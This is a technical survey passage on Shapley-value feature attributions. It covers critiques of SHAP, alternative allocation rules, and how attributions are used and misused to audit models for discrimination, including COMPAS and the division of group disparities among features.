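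Their other objections concern how people explain things. People usually explain why one thing happened instead of a particular alternative. A Shapley explanation compares a prediction with the average output, which may be a number no real person receives. It also averages over many comparisons, whereas people pick the few that matter. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton in which a beetle's wings grow longer at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to cite the temperature, because the wings would still have grown longer with only one of the mutations, but not at other temperatures.

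The Shapley value handles this case better than the objection suggests. If long wings are worth 1, the game is the same as the earlier three-party vote, with temperature in place of the large party. Temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. This ranking agrees with people's preference, although the numbers don't show that temperature was necessary and that neither mutation was necessary.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value is a poor general solution and that explanations should start from a specific use. They cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. This evidence concerns how people use SHAP, which better axioms would not change.

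### When irrelevant features outrank relevant ones

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) made a more radical attack in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They start from a logical definition of an explanation. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing them at the person's values guarantees that prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. An irrelevant feature never has to be fixed to guarantee the prediction or changed to reverse it.

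In a second paper, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they give a model with four features, each 0 or 1. The output is 1 if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, and 0 otherwise. All 16 inputs are equally likely. In the input to be explained, all four features are 1, so the output is 0.

Fixing x₁, x₂ and x₃ at 1 guarantees this output, because all three are then 1 instead of exactly two. No other minimal set of features guarantees it, so x₄ is irrelevant. The table shows x₄'s marginal contribution to each kind of coalition.

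| Known features among x₁, x₂, x₃ | Worth without x₄ | Worth with x₄ | Marginal contribution of x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| One | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a random order, x₄ is equally likely to follow none, one, two or three of the others, so its share is the plain average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.17. The shares must add up to 0 − 3/16, which leaves about −0.12 for each of the other three, so the irrelevant feature has the largest share in absolute terms. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that models like this exist for every number of features from four up. They don't show how often models trained on real data behave this way.

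The features are independent, so the interventional and conditional games are identical, and better handling of correlations would not help. The share of 0.17 for x₄ does correctly reflect the model's behavior. When x₄ is 0, the output is always 0, so learning that x₄ is 1 raises the expected output, which the other features then bring down. But the share would still mislead someone who wanted to reverse the decision and started with the feature that has the largest share.

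Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe an even simpler case. A model outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. When x₁ = 0, it outputs 1.5 if x₂ = 1 and −0.5 if x₂ = 0. For a person with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, the value of x₁ alone guarantees the output. If x₁ joins first, it raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1. If it joins second, it lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These two contributions cancel, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets all of the 0.25 increase from 0.75 to 1. A Shapley share of 0 can therefore mean either that a feature has no effect or that its effects in different orders cancel out.

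The group no longer blames the Shapley value. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) attribute the failures entirely to the value function. Their remedy, which *The Explanation Game* (2025) also adopts, is to value coalitions as in a vote, giving a coalition 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. An irrelevant feature never turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one, so it is a dummy and gets 0. In the four-feature example, x₁, x₂ and x₃ now get 1/3 each and x₄ gets 0. In the two-feature example, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

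The old and new shares satisfy the same four axioms, which is strong evidence that the axioms alone can't identify a good explanation. The new shares always add up to 1, so they no longer divide the difference between the prediction and the average, and they don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output. For a model that predicts a number, someone must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction.

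### Other ways to divide

An analyst can also keep the value function and replace the Shapley value with another rule. The Banzhaf index, which weights every coalition equally, doesn't satisfy efficiency. In the four-feature example with the original value function, it assigns 0.21 to x₄ and −0.07 to each of the others. These add up to 0 instead of the −0.19 that efficiency requires, and the irrelevant feature, x₄, is even further ahead of the others than under the Shapley value. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) conclude more generally that an allocation rule can't correct a poorly chosen value function.

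They describe two large families of rules that keep efficiency. Rules in the Weber set average marginal contributions over orders, as the Shapley value does, but they can weight some orders more than others. Asymmetric Shapley values, which add causes before their effects, belong to this family. So does the fixed-order rule that gave nearly all the credit to x₃. Every rule in this family violates symmetry unless it weights all orders equally.

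The Harsanyi set uses the decomposition of a game into simple games, one for each group of players. Each group's amount is called its dividend, and a rule specifies how the members split it. The Shapley value splits every dividend equally. In the earlier conditional game, the dividends are 1 for x₁, 0.8 for x₂ and −0.8 for the pair, so the Shapley value gives shares of 0.6 and 0.4. Assigning the whole −0.8 to x₂ gives 1 and 0 instead, and assigning it to x₁ gives 0.2 and 0.8. An analyst can therefore reach either side's answer in the dispute over correlations without changing the value function, but has to justify treating the two features differently.

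Il Idrissi and colleagues consider efficiency the one indispensable axiom, because it ties the shares to the quantity people want explained. But efficiency alone permits all of these divisions, so choosing among them requires another argument.

One of their examples shows that the allocation rule can sometimes make up for the value function. The model is f = x₁ + x₂, and an unused feature x₃ has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. The total to divide is the variance of the output. The Shapley shares for x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.34, 0.5 and 0.16, so the unused feature gets some of the credit. A rule called proportional marginal effects gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It splits the total based on how much explained variance is lost when features are removed, and a feature gets nothing if removing it leaves the explained variance unchanged. The rule treats identical players identically, but it isn't additive, because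 the proportions it uses change from game to game.

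## Does a protected attribute's share show whether a model discriminates?

In *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*, Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) warn against reading a small share for sex or race as evidence that a model is fair, because a model can produce different outcomes for two groups without using group membership as an input.

Suppose a lender approves only applicants with high savings, and 70% of men but 30% of women have high savings. The approval rates differ by 40 percentage points, yet sex has an interventional share of 0 for every applicant because the model doesn't use it. Sex can also have a nonzero share when men and women have the same average score. Suppose another lender scores applicants on their savings, which gives men an average of 60 points and women 50, and then adds 10 points for every woman. Both groups now average 60, but with equal numbers of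 men and women, sex has a share of +5 for each woman and −5 for each man.

### Direct use and unequal outcomes

The law distinguishes between disparate treatment (direct discrimination), which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, and disparate impact (indirect discrimination), which means using a seemingly neutral rule that puts a group at a disadvantage. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), developers usually try to avoid disparate treatment by leaving protected attributes out of the model. But proxies for those attributes remain, and the paper notes that someone could argue that a model trained on proxies still treats people differently. Proxies can also be hard to spot. For example, *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history, can reveal gender.

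Whether a model uses the attribute itself can still matter a great deal. Datta and colleagues describe a moving company whose hiring model has gender and weight-lifting ability among its inputs. When an analyst replaces every woman's gender with a random value, the model hires just as many women as before. Randomizing their lifting ability instead increases the number. The model therefore relies on lifting ability, which the company may be able to defend as a business necessity. An interventional share of 0 for gender would support that defence, but it would not show how many women the company hires.

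The share is enough to answer both questions when a model is linear and its features are statistically independent. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) proves that, in this case, the protected attribute has a share of 0 for everyone exactly when the model's output is independent of that attribute. Independent features rule out proxies, so the result rarely applies to real data.

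A protected attribute's share can look negligible even when the model uses the attribute directly. Summary charts usually rank features by the average absolute value of their shares. Suppose a credit model deducts 50 points from members of a minority that makes up 1% of applicants. Each member gets a share of −49.5 and everyone else gets +0.5, so the average absolute value is about 1 point. If the minority made up half of the applicants, the same deduction would produce an average of 25 points. Averaging the shares separately within each group avoids this problem.

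### Classifiers with and without gender

Datta and colleagues trained four types of classifier on each of two datasets, once with gender as an input and once without. One, the Adult dataset, comes from the US census and records whether people earn more than $50,000. The other comes from a survey of Americans born in the early 1980s and records whether they have a history of arrests.

The table shows the influence of gender when the model includes it, measured as the probability that replacing a person's gender with a random value changes their classification. This probability is not a Shapley share, but like an interventional share, it is 0 for any model that leaves gender out. The last two columns give women's rate of positive classifications divided by men's, so 1 would mean equal rates.

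| Dataset and classifier | Influence of gender when included | Ratio with gender | Ratio without gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.036 | 0.286 | 0.295 |
| Adult, support vector machine | 0.044 | 0.377 | 0.312 |
| Adult, decision tree | 0.023 | 0.302 | 0.377 |
| Adult, random forest | 0.012 | 0.315 | 0.302 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.135 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.096 |
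| Arrests, decision tree | 0.116 | 0.335 | 0.228 |
| Arrests, random forest | 0.109 | 0.223 | 0.129 |

Datta and colleagues label these figures "group disparity" in their table and "disparate impact ratio" in their text. The figures must be ratios, because the correlations reported for Adult rule out differences this large.

For the logistic regression on Adult, removing gender reduced its influence from 0.036 to 0 but hardly changed the disparity. The disparity changed more for other classifiers, and four of the eight ratios moved closer to 1 while four moved further away. Gender's influence was also a poor guide to the size of the disparity. It was lowest, at 0.012, in the random forest on Adult, yet that model classified women as positive at less than a third of the rate for men.

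The influence measure detects discrimination that works through the attribute itself. In a simulation, Datta and colleagues assigned people to ZIP codes at random. In some ZIP codes, they gave everyone in the protected group a negative classification. As the proportion of these ZIP codes grew, the influence of gender rose almost linearly.

### A model retrained to ignore sex

A developer can reduce a protected attribute's share to zero and leave the outcomes almost unchanged. Begley and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset, then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex, using a technique from Dimanov and others. The new model's output no longer depended on sex as an input. It still made the same prediction as the original for more than 98% of people in the test data, and the demographic parity gap fell only from 0.193 to 0.184.

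The share of sex dropped to zero, while the shares of marital status and relationship increased. The relationship feature has values such as "husband" and "wife", so it often reveals a person's sex. Begley and colleagues consider the zero a correct explanation, since the model ignores the entry for sex. But ignoring that entry does not ensure demographic parity, which requires the output to be statistically independent of sex. In the similar experiment by Frye and colleagues described earlier, the conditional share of sex hardly changed after retraining.

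A lower share for sex in a new version of a model is therefore weak evidence of progress unless the gap has also narrowed. Some changes in shares are also accidental, because two training runs can divide credit differently among correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares the reliability of auditing a single model when features are correlated to a coin flip.

Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari (2026), in *FairLint-DL*, found the same pattern with race. Their tool checks a dataset for bias by training a small neural network on it. On Adult, the SHAP importance of race was only 0.010, compared with 0.891 for years of education and 0.690 for age. Yet the ratio between the racial groups' rates of positive predictions was 0.564, well below the four-fifths threshold. Rathod and Tizpaz-Niari suggest that race affects the predictions through correlated features.

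The small size of the minority groups doesn't explain the low importance of race. About 85% of the people in Adult are white. If the network treated all the other racial groups alike, an importance of 0.010 would correspond to a direct effect of about 0.04 on the log odds, which changes the odds by only about 4%. The evidence has other limits. It comes from the tool's own network rather than a model in use, it covers 500 people, and the tool divides every protected attribute into two groups, although race has five categories in Adult.

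### Flagging an attribute the model never sees

Unlike an interventional share, a conditional share can be nonzero for an attribute that the model doesn't use. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, consider this property essential for studying fairness. Otherwise, they argue, a model that leaves out race would automatically count as fair.

Mase and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. Its formula is proprietary, and race is not one of its inputs. They used records of 5,278 Black and White defendants from Broward County, Florida, and coded each prediction as 1 if COMPAS placed the defendant in the top six of its ten risk bands and 0 otherwise.

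Cohort Shapley calculates conditional shares by the exact matching described earlier, so a coalition's value is the average prediction among defendants with the same values for the coalition's features. Exact matching is unreliable when few people share the same values, but the five features here (age group, number of prior crimes, type of charge, race and gender) form only 120 combinations, with an average of 44 defendants in each. The method uses existing predictions, so it needs no access to the model and never creates an impossible input.

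Race's share was positive for every Black defendant and negative for every White defendant, averaging +0.067 and −0.101 respectively. The average shares of all five features sum to +0.098 for Black defendants and −0.148 for White defendants. By efficiency, the two groups' rates of high-risk predictions differed by about 25 percentage points, of which race's shares make up about 17.

COMPAS did not have access to race, so these numbers cannot mean that it used race. If race is added first, its marginal contribution is the difference between the group's average prediction and the overall average, whatever the cause. If race is added last, its contribution reflects the remaining difference between Black and White defendants who match on the other four features. That difference may come from information COMPAS uses that is correlated with race but missing from this dataset. Mase and colleagues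 warn that including a missing variable could change the size or even the sign of some effects, and they draw no conclusion about whether COMPAS is fair. Their method also cannot establish whether a particular Black defendant would have received a lower score if they had been White.

When Mase and colleagues explained actual reoffending instead of COMPAS's predictions, the average shares of race were +0.032 and −0.048, about half as large as those for the predictions. Race was therefore more strongly associated with the predictions than with the outcomes. This difference is a better reason to investigate COMPAS than the shares for predictions alone, but it doesn't identify the cause.

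A small conditional share can also mislead, as the results for gender show. For women, gender's average share was −0.002 in the predictions but −0.085 in actual reoffending, so the predictions hardly reflected women's lower rate of reoffending. When Mase and colleagues explained false alarms (defendants whom COMPAS wrongly predicted would reoffend), gender's average share for women was +0.044. The −0.002 also combines opposite averages of −0.025 for Black women and +0.025 for White women.

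A conditional share can be 0 for everyone even when outcomes differ between groups. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which x₁ is −2, −1, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the protected attribute is x₂ = x₁². If the model is f = x₁, the average score is 0 in both groups, so learning x₂ never changes the expected score and its conditional share is 0. Its interventional share is also 0, because the model doesn't use x₂. But a lender that approves scores above 1.5 would approve half of the group with x₂ = 4 and nobody in the group with x₂ = 1. Explaining the approval decision instead of the score would give x₂ a non-zero conditional share, though its interventional share would still be 0.

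### Equal shares and equal outcomes

An auditor can also compare the shares of all the features between groups. Mougan and colleagues say that a model provides "equal treatment" if the joint distribution of these shares is the same in every group. Equal treatment implies demographic parity because each prediction is the reference value plus the sum of its shares, so the predictions also have the same distribution in every group.

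Demographic parity does not imply equal treatment in this sense. Suppose two groups are the same size. Everyone in group A has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and everyone in group B has x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The model f = x₁ + x₂ gives everyone a score of 1, so demographic parity holds. In the interventional game, the shares of x₁ and x₂ are +0.5 and −0.5 in group A but −0.5 and +0.5 in group B, so equal treatment fails.

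If auditors compare only the sizes of the shares, as many summary charts do, they can find equal sizes when the groups' scores differ and different sizes when the scores are equal. With the same two groups and the model f = x₁, the share of x₁ has a size of 0.5 in each group, but group A scores 1 and group B scores 0. If group A makes up 80% of the population and the model is f = x₁ + x₂, everyone scores 1, but the shares have a size of 0.2 in group A and 0.8 in group B.

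| What is equal between the groups | Does this imply demographic parity? | Does demographic parity imply this? |
|---|---|---|
| The protected attribute's share | No | No |
| The average size of each feature's share | No | No |
| The joint distribution of all signed shares | Yes | No |

Whether a model satisfies equal treatment can depend on the value function. When everybody scores 1, every coalition in the conditional game has value 1, so all the conditional shares are 0 in both groups. The model therefore satisfies equal treatment with conditional shares, even though it violates it with interventional ones. Mougan and colleagues use a similar but noisier example, in which both kinds of shares differ between the groups.

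### Testing for equal treatment

To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues split a dataset into three parts. They train the model on the first part and calculate Shapley values for people in the second. They train another classifier, the "inspector", to predict each person's protected attribute from those values. They measure the inspector's performance on the third part by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a statistical test shows whether the inspector's AUC differs significantly from 0.5.

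The simulations used three features, one of which was correlated with the protected attribute. The inspector's AUC rose with that correlation when the model used the feature, but stayed near 0.5 when the outcome didn't depend on it. In the second case, an inspector given the features themselves instead of their shares raised a false alarm, because it detected a difference between the groups that didn't affect the model.

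Mougan and colleagues also tested models that predict income from US census survey data, comparing pairs of racial groups. Inspectors given the shares had higher AUCs than inspectors given only the predictions, and education was a major source of the differences. The shares contain all the information in the predictions and more, so the higher AUCs are not evidence of more discrimination.

The test can miss discrimination if the model takes the protected attribute as an input, because Mougan and colleagues exclude that attribute from the inspector's data. In the earlier example of a lender that approves every man and refuses every woman, sex receives all the credit, so an inspector that isn't given the share for sex would detect no discrimination. The proof that equal treatment implies demographic parity requires the shares of all the model's inputs.

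"Equal treatment" is also a questionable name for what the test measures. The main argument for looking beyond outcomes is that a model could favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so that the two biases cancel in the overall rates (Ferrara, 2026, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*). Ferrara, who helped develop the test, writes that an inspector that does better than chance proves the model treats the groups differently.

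This claim is too strong. Suppose a model scores everyone only by years of education, and one group has more education on average. The model applies the same rule to everyone, but education's shares differ between the groups, so the inspector can use them to predict group membership. With only one feature, the shares contain the same information as the predictions, so the test is equivalent to a test of demographic parity. A positive result shows that features the model uses are distributed differently in the two groups or that the model applies different rules to them, but the inspector's AUC isn't enough to determine which.

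The inspector can indicate which features' shares differ most between the groups. Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, test this one feature at a time and find that age, working hours and marital status contribute to the gap between men and women in the Adult dataset. Their method is one of a family that divides the gap itself among the features.

### Comparing similar people

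Matching people across groups is closer to what people usually mean by equal treatment. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes a test by Wang, Huang and Yao that pairs similar people from different groups and checks whether their feature attributions have the same distribution. In the education example, two people with the same education would have the same shares, so the model would pass even though the groups' average scores differ.

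Wang, Huang and Yao tried the test on eight datasets and found models that were fair in both outcomes and attributions, in only one of the two, and in neither. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that the two kinds of fairness are independent, but the four combinations prove only that neither kind guarantees the other. The two could still tend to occur together. The result of a matching test also depends on which features are used to match people. If an auditor matches people on a proxy, such as occupation, the test treats differences due to occupation as legitimate.

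A 2025 measure called Explanation Difference compares each person with a hypothetical copy who differs only in the protected attribute. It adds up the absolute differences between their feature attributions, so 0 is the ideal result. This can reveal that a model weighs debts more heavily for one group than for another. But if the protected attribute isn't an input, changing it has no effect and the measure is 0, even if the model relies heavily on proxies. Popoola and Sheppard note that the hypothetical copy may be unrealistic if the features that the protected attribute affects are left unchanged.

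A company could also manipulate the shares. Popoola and Sheppard describe an attack in which a discriminatory model detects the artificial inputs that SHAP creates and switches to a harmless rule for them, so the explanations look fair while the model still discriminates against real people. They conclude that no method that only observes a model's outputs can certify that its reasoning is fair. Their argument assumes that the model can behave differently on the auditor's queries than in actual use. Interventional calculations make this easier because they combine values from different people into artificial inputs. Cohort Shapley uses only predictions for real people, so the model has no such inputs to detect. Even under this attack, an auditor can measure the gap between groups from the company's actual decisions.

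## How can a gap between groups be divided among features?

The size of a gap between two groups is not enough to identify which features produce it. In a disparity game, the players are still the model's features, but the value function measures the gap instead of one person's prediction, so each feature's share is a part of the gap.

*On Explaining Unfairness*, a survey by Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues (2024), found only a couple of methods that use Shapley values to explain unfairness. Most methods use counterfactuals, which are altered versions of refused applicants that the model would approve. A group's "burden" is the average distance between its refused members and their altered versions.

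### Randomising one feature at a time

Datta and colleagues measured a feature's effect on the gap before anyone divided the gap into shares. Let D be the absolute difference between two groups' rates of positive classification. In Datta and colleagues' formula, the influence of feature i on group disparity is

D(original data) − D(data with feature i randomised)

Randomising again gives each person a random value for that feature alone. If this narrows the gap, the feature's influence is positive, meaning its real values contribute to the gap.

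For an income classifier trained on the Adult dataset, the chart of influences on the gap between men and women shows −0.09 for marital status, −0.07 for sex and +0.09 for relationship. Datta and colleagues write that most inputs have negative influence because randomising them would reduce the disparity. These numbers are the gap after randomising minus the gap before, so their signs are the reverse of the formula's. By the formula, the influences are +0.09 for marital status, +0.07 for sex and −0.09 for relationship. Marital status therefore contributes more to the gap than sex itself does, and the real values of relationship narrow the gap by as much as those of marital status widen it.

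The same correction applies to Datta and colleagues' classifier for arrests. Randomising drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 0.08, so drug history's influence on the gap is −0.08. They conclude that using drug history made the decisions fairer by race, even though it is correlated with race. Race itself had an influence of only about 0.01.

These influences don't have to add up to the gap, so they are not shares of it. Suppose a lender approves only applicants with high income, high savings and a steady job. Everyone in one group has all three, nobody in the other group has any, and the groups are the same size, so the gap in approval rates is 1. Randomising any one feature leaves half of the first group with all three and still nobody in the second, so each feature has an influence of 0.5, and the total is 1.5. Using the absolute value of the gap also means that a feature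 has an influence of 0 if randomising it turns a 5-point disadvantage for women into a 5-point advantage.

### A value function for the gap

Begley and colleagues built a game whose shares do add up to the gap. Their model f gives the probability of a favourable decision, and groups 0 and 1 make up proportions p₀ and p₁ of the population.

The first step is to give each person a weight w, which is 1/p₀ for members of group 0 and −1/p₁ for members of group 1. If group 1 makes up 20% of applicants, the weights are 1.25 and −5. The average of w × f(x) over the whole population is then

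p₀ × (1/p₀) × (average output in group 0) − p₁ × (1/p₁) × (average output in group 1)

The proportions cancel, which leaves the difference between the two averages, so the weights turn a gap between groups into an ordinary population average.

The next step fills in the missing features. For one person, a coalition S is worth

w × E[f(x_S, X_R)]

where X_R again stands for the missing features of a randomly drawn person. The weight always depends on the person's real group, even if the protected attribute is an input and the calculation replaces its value. Averaging over everyone gives the worth of S in the disparity game:

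v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | group 0] − E[f(x_S, X_R) | group 1]

v(S) is the gap that would remain if the model received people's real values for the features in S and random values for the rest. If all the values were random, both groups would have the same average output, so v(∅) = 0. If all the values were real, the gap would be the demographic parity gap, so v(N) equals that gap. By efficiency, the features' shares add up to v(N), with no reference value to subtract because v(∅) = 0. Apart from the absolute value, the influence defined by Datta and colleagues is a feature's marginal contribution when it joins last.

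In a neural network that Begley and colleagues trained on the Adult dataset, marital status contributed more to accuracy than any other feature and also contributed a lot to the gap between groups. After they retrained the network to ignore sex, the features' shares still had to add up to the remaining gap, so a developer can hide a feature's share but not the total.

The total depends on whether f is a score or a decision. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.55 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.45, the gap in scores is 0.10. A lender that approves applicants who score above 0.5 approves everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, so the gap in decisions is 1.

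### One gap, two findings about the attribute

Suppose a lender approves 30% of applicants who have a steady job, chosen at random, and refuses everyone else. The model is f = 0.3x₁, where x₁ is 1 for applicants with a steady job and 0 otherwise. In group 0, 80% of applicants have a steady job, and in group 1, 40% do, so the approval rates are 0.24 and 0.12, a gap of 0.12. The players are x₁ and the protected attribute, which the model doesn't use.

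| Coalition | Interventional worth | Conditional worth |
|---|---|---|
| No features | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Protected attribute | 0 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Only the third row differs. When the protected attribute is the only known feature, the interventional calculation draws x₁ from all applicants, so both groups have the same average output. The conditional calculation draws x₁ from the person's own group, which reproduces the full gap. Averaging over the two joining orders gives these shares:

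- Interventional: 0.12 for x₁ and 0 for the attribute.
- Conditional: (0.12 + 0)/2 = 0.06 for each.

The total is the same, but an auditor would report that the attribute accounts for either none of the gap or half of it.

The conditional result follows from a general property of the game. If a coalition includes the protected attribute, averaging the conditional expectations within each group gives that group's average output, so the coalition's value is the whole gap for any model. The attribute therefore gets the full gap when it joins first, and other features add nothing after it has joined.

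Conditional shares can still help distinguish direct use of the attribute from use of a proxy. Suppose the groups are the same size and the lender ignores jobs but approves members of group 0 at a rate 12 points higher. The gap is again 0.12, but the conditional shares are now 0.11 for the attribute and 0.01 for x₁, instead of 0.06 each. The attribute's share should therefore be compared with 0.06, its value when the model relies on one proxy, rather than with 0.

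Leaving the attribute out of the game removes the disagreement in the first example, because x₁ is then the only player and both value functions assign it the whole 0.12. The attribute is still needed to measure the gap, since it determines who belongs to which group.

### Gaps among people with the same outcome

Equalised odds compares people with the same real outcome, so it requires a separate game for each outcome. Begley and colleagues replace p₀ and p₁ with the groups' proportions among people with that outcome, and average only over those people. The shares then add up to the gap between the groups among people with that outcome, such as applicants who would repay.

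Suppose half of each group would repay. In group 0, 90% of those who would repay and 70% of those who would default have steady jobs. In group 1, 70% and 10% do. The overall proportions are still 80% and 40%, but there are now two gaps to divide. The gap is 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.06 among those who would repay and 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.18 among those who would default. Most of the disparity therefore comes from approving more future defaulters in group 0. The interventional shares assign both gaps entirely to x₁.

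The conditional version also requires choosing which people the missing feature values are drawn from. If they are drawn only from people with the same outcome, x₁ and the attribute each get 0.03 of the first gap. If they are drawn from everyone, the attribute alone is worth 0.12 in a game with only 0.06 to divide. The attribute then gets all 0.06, and x₁, the only feature the model uses, gets 0. Begley and colleagues mention the conditional option only for the basic game, so an analyst who uses it for equalised odds has to say which group they drew from.

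The same weighting works for conditional demographic parity, which compares people who share a feature the analyst accepts as a legitimate basis for a decision. In the earlier admissions example, each department in the "fair" data admits men and women at equal rates. A model that reproduces those rates has no gap to divide within either department, even though the overall gap is large.

### Averaging ordinary shares by group

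Anyone who already has ordinary SHAP values can divide the gap without running a new game. Each person's weight multiplies the worth of every coalition, so it also multiplies every share. Averaging the weighted shares over the population gives a simple formula for feature i's share of the gap:

Φᵢ = (average of φᵢ in group 0) − (average of φᵢ in group 1)

Lundberg proposed this calculation in 2020. In *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021), Pan, Cui and colleagues write his proposal and the one by Begley and colleagues as the same formula. For a linear model with interventional shares, the formula reduces to the feature's coefficient times the difference between the groups' averages for that feature. In the lending example, this is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.12.

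SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* tests the idea on 10,000 simulated loan applicants. The model predicts default from job history, reported income, credit inquiries and late payments. Real default risk doesn't depend on sex, so any gap in predicted risk comes from an error. When the simulation under-reports women's incomes by up to $30,000, women's average predicted risk rises, and SHAP attributes the gap to reported income. When it under-reports women's late payments, their predicted risk falls, and SHAP attributes the gap to late payments.

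Errors in the recorded outcomes are harder to locate. If the training data under-reports women's defaults, there is no measurable gap at first, because none of the four features reveals sex. When a shopping score correlated with sex is added, the model uses it to reproduce the error. Shapley values then attribute the gap to the score, even though the score was measured correctly.

In another run, this error lowers women's predicted risk while under-reported job histories raise it. The two effects roughly cancel, so the overall gap is too small to detect, but each effect appears in its feature's share. When sex becomes an input, the shopping score's share moves to sex, while job history's share stays the same. According to SHAP's documentation, the shift in the shopping score's share indicates bias in the recorded outcomes, and job history's unchanged share indicates bias in that feature.

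That interpretation works because the simulation's designer knows that men and women have the same real risk. If their risks differed for reasons missing from the data, the share attributed to sex would include that difference too. The documentation describes a similar limit for income, since the shares would look the same whether women's incomes were under-reported or really lower. The simulation is also an easy test because every decision tree in the model has a single split, so the features don't interact and each one's interventional contribution is the same regardless of the order in which features are added.

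Ferrara objects that Lundberg's method is neither sufficient nor necessary to prove demographic parity. The objection is correct if demographic parity means that both groups have the same distribution of scores, because the method compares only averages. For yes-or-no decisions, however, equal averages mean equal approval rates, so demographic parity holds exactly when the total is 0.

Individual features can have nonzero shares even when the gap between groups is 0. In Mougan and colleagues' example of two offsetting features, the scores have the same distribution in both groups, but the features' interventional shares of the gap are +4 and −4.

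### Dividing information instead of a difference

In *Quantifying Feature Contributions to Overall Disparity Using Information Theory*, Dutta, Venkatesh and Grover (2022) take the mutual information I(Z; Ŷ) between the protected attribute Z and the decision Ŷ and divide it among the features. Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning the decision reduces uncertainty about a person's group. It is 0 if the decision is independent of the group. For two equally large groups, it is 1 if the decision always reveals the group, but only about 0.018 if the approval rates are 24% and 12%. Swapping the rates would give the same number, so it doesn't show which group is at a disadvantage.

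Dutta and colleagues propose two value functions:

- Interventional: v(S) = I(Z; Ŷ(S)), where Ŷ(S) is the decision with every missing feature set to a constant.
- Potential contribution: v(S) = Red(Z : (Ŷ, X_S)), the redundant information, which is the information about the group that the decision and the features in S both contain.

The potential contribution requires only a record of people's features and the decisions they received, so it suits an auditor who cannot run the model, or a process in which humans make the final decision.

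In Dutta and colleagues' first example, two course scores are always equal and both carry information about the protected attribute, but the admission decision uses only the first. The total is 1/2 bit. The interventional shares are 1/2 and 0, while the potential contributions are 1/4 each, the same disagreement as in the lending example. Dutta and colleagues credit the second score because it could produce the same disparity if it replaced the first.

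The two methods agree in another example. The first score is Z + U, where U is ability, and the second score is U. Z and U are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The decision subtracts the second score from the first, leaving Z. The first score alone gives 1/2 bit of information about Z, the second alone gives none, and together they give 1 bit. Both methods therefore assign 3/4 to the first score and 1/4 to the second. The second score gets credit because subtracting it removes the noise that would otherwise hide the group.

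In the third example, which involves masked discrimination, a university admits high scorers from one group and low scorers from the other. Half of each group has a high score, so the admission rates are equal and the total is 0 bits. If the calculation fixes everyone's score at one value, admission depends entirely on the group, so the protected attribute alone is worth 1 bit. The interventional shares are +1/2 for the attribute and −1/2 for the score. Both potential contributions are 0.

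The result here depends heavily on how missing features are filled in. In Begley and colleagues' game, the missing score is random instead of constant. Half of each group would then gain admission, so the attribute alone has a value of 0, and both interventional shares are 0. An auditor who used that game would find that every share is 0 and could miss a policy that rejects every high scorer in one group. Comparing the groups' admission rates among high scorers would reveal the policy immediately.

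Potential contributions are never negative. They add up to the information about the group that the decision shares with the recorded features, which can be less than the total disparity. The recorded features can't explain the rest, which may arise, for example, because an interviewer knew the applicant's group. In a simulated admissions dataset, recommendation letters received a positive share although they were independent of gender, because they helped separate the influence of gender on a test score from that of ability.

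### Groups as players

Amri-Jouidel and colleagues begin with the groups themselves as the players. The coalition of both groups is worth a rate for the whole population, such as the approval rate, and each group alone is worth its own rate. With two groups, the first group's share is

φ₁ = ½[v({1, 2}) + v({1}) − v({2})]

and the second group's share has v({1}) and v({2}) the other way round. If the groups in the lending example are the same size, the overall approval rate is 0.18, and the shares are 0.15 and 0.03. Their sum is the overall rate and their difference is the gap of 0.12.

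The difference between the groups' shares always equals the difference between their rates, because the overall rate cancels. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues correctly conclude that a classifier meets a group fairness criterion exactly when the groups' shares are equal, but the first stage only restates the gap. The second stage divides each group's share among the features. The difference between a feature's contributions to the two shares is its part of the gap.

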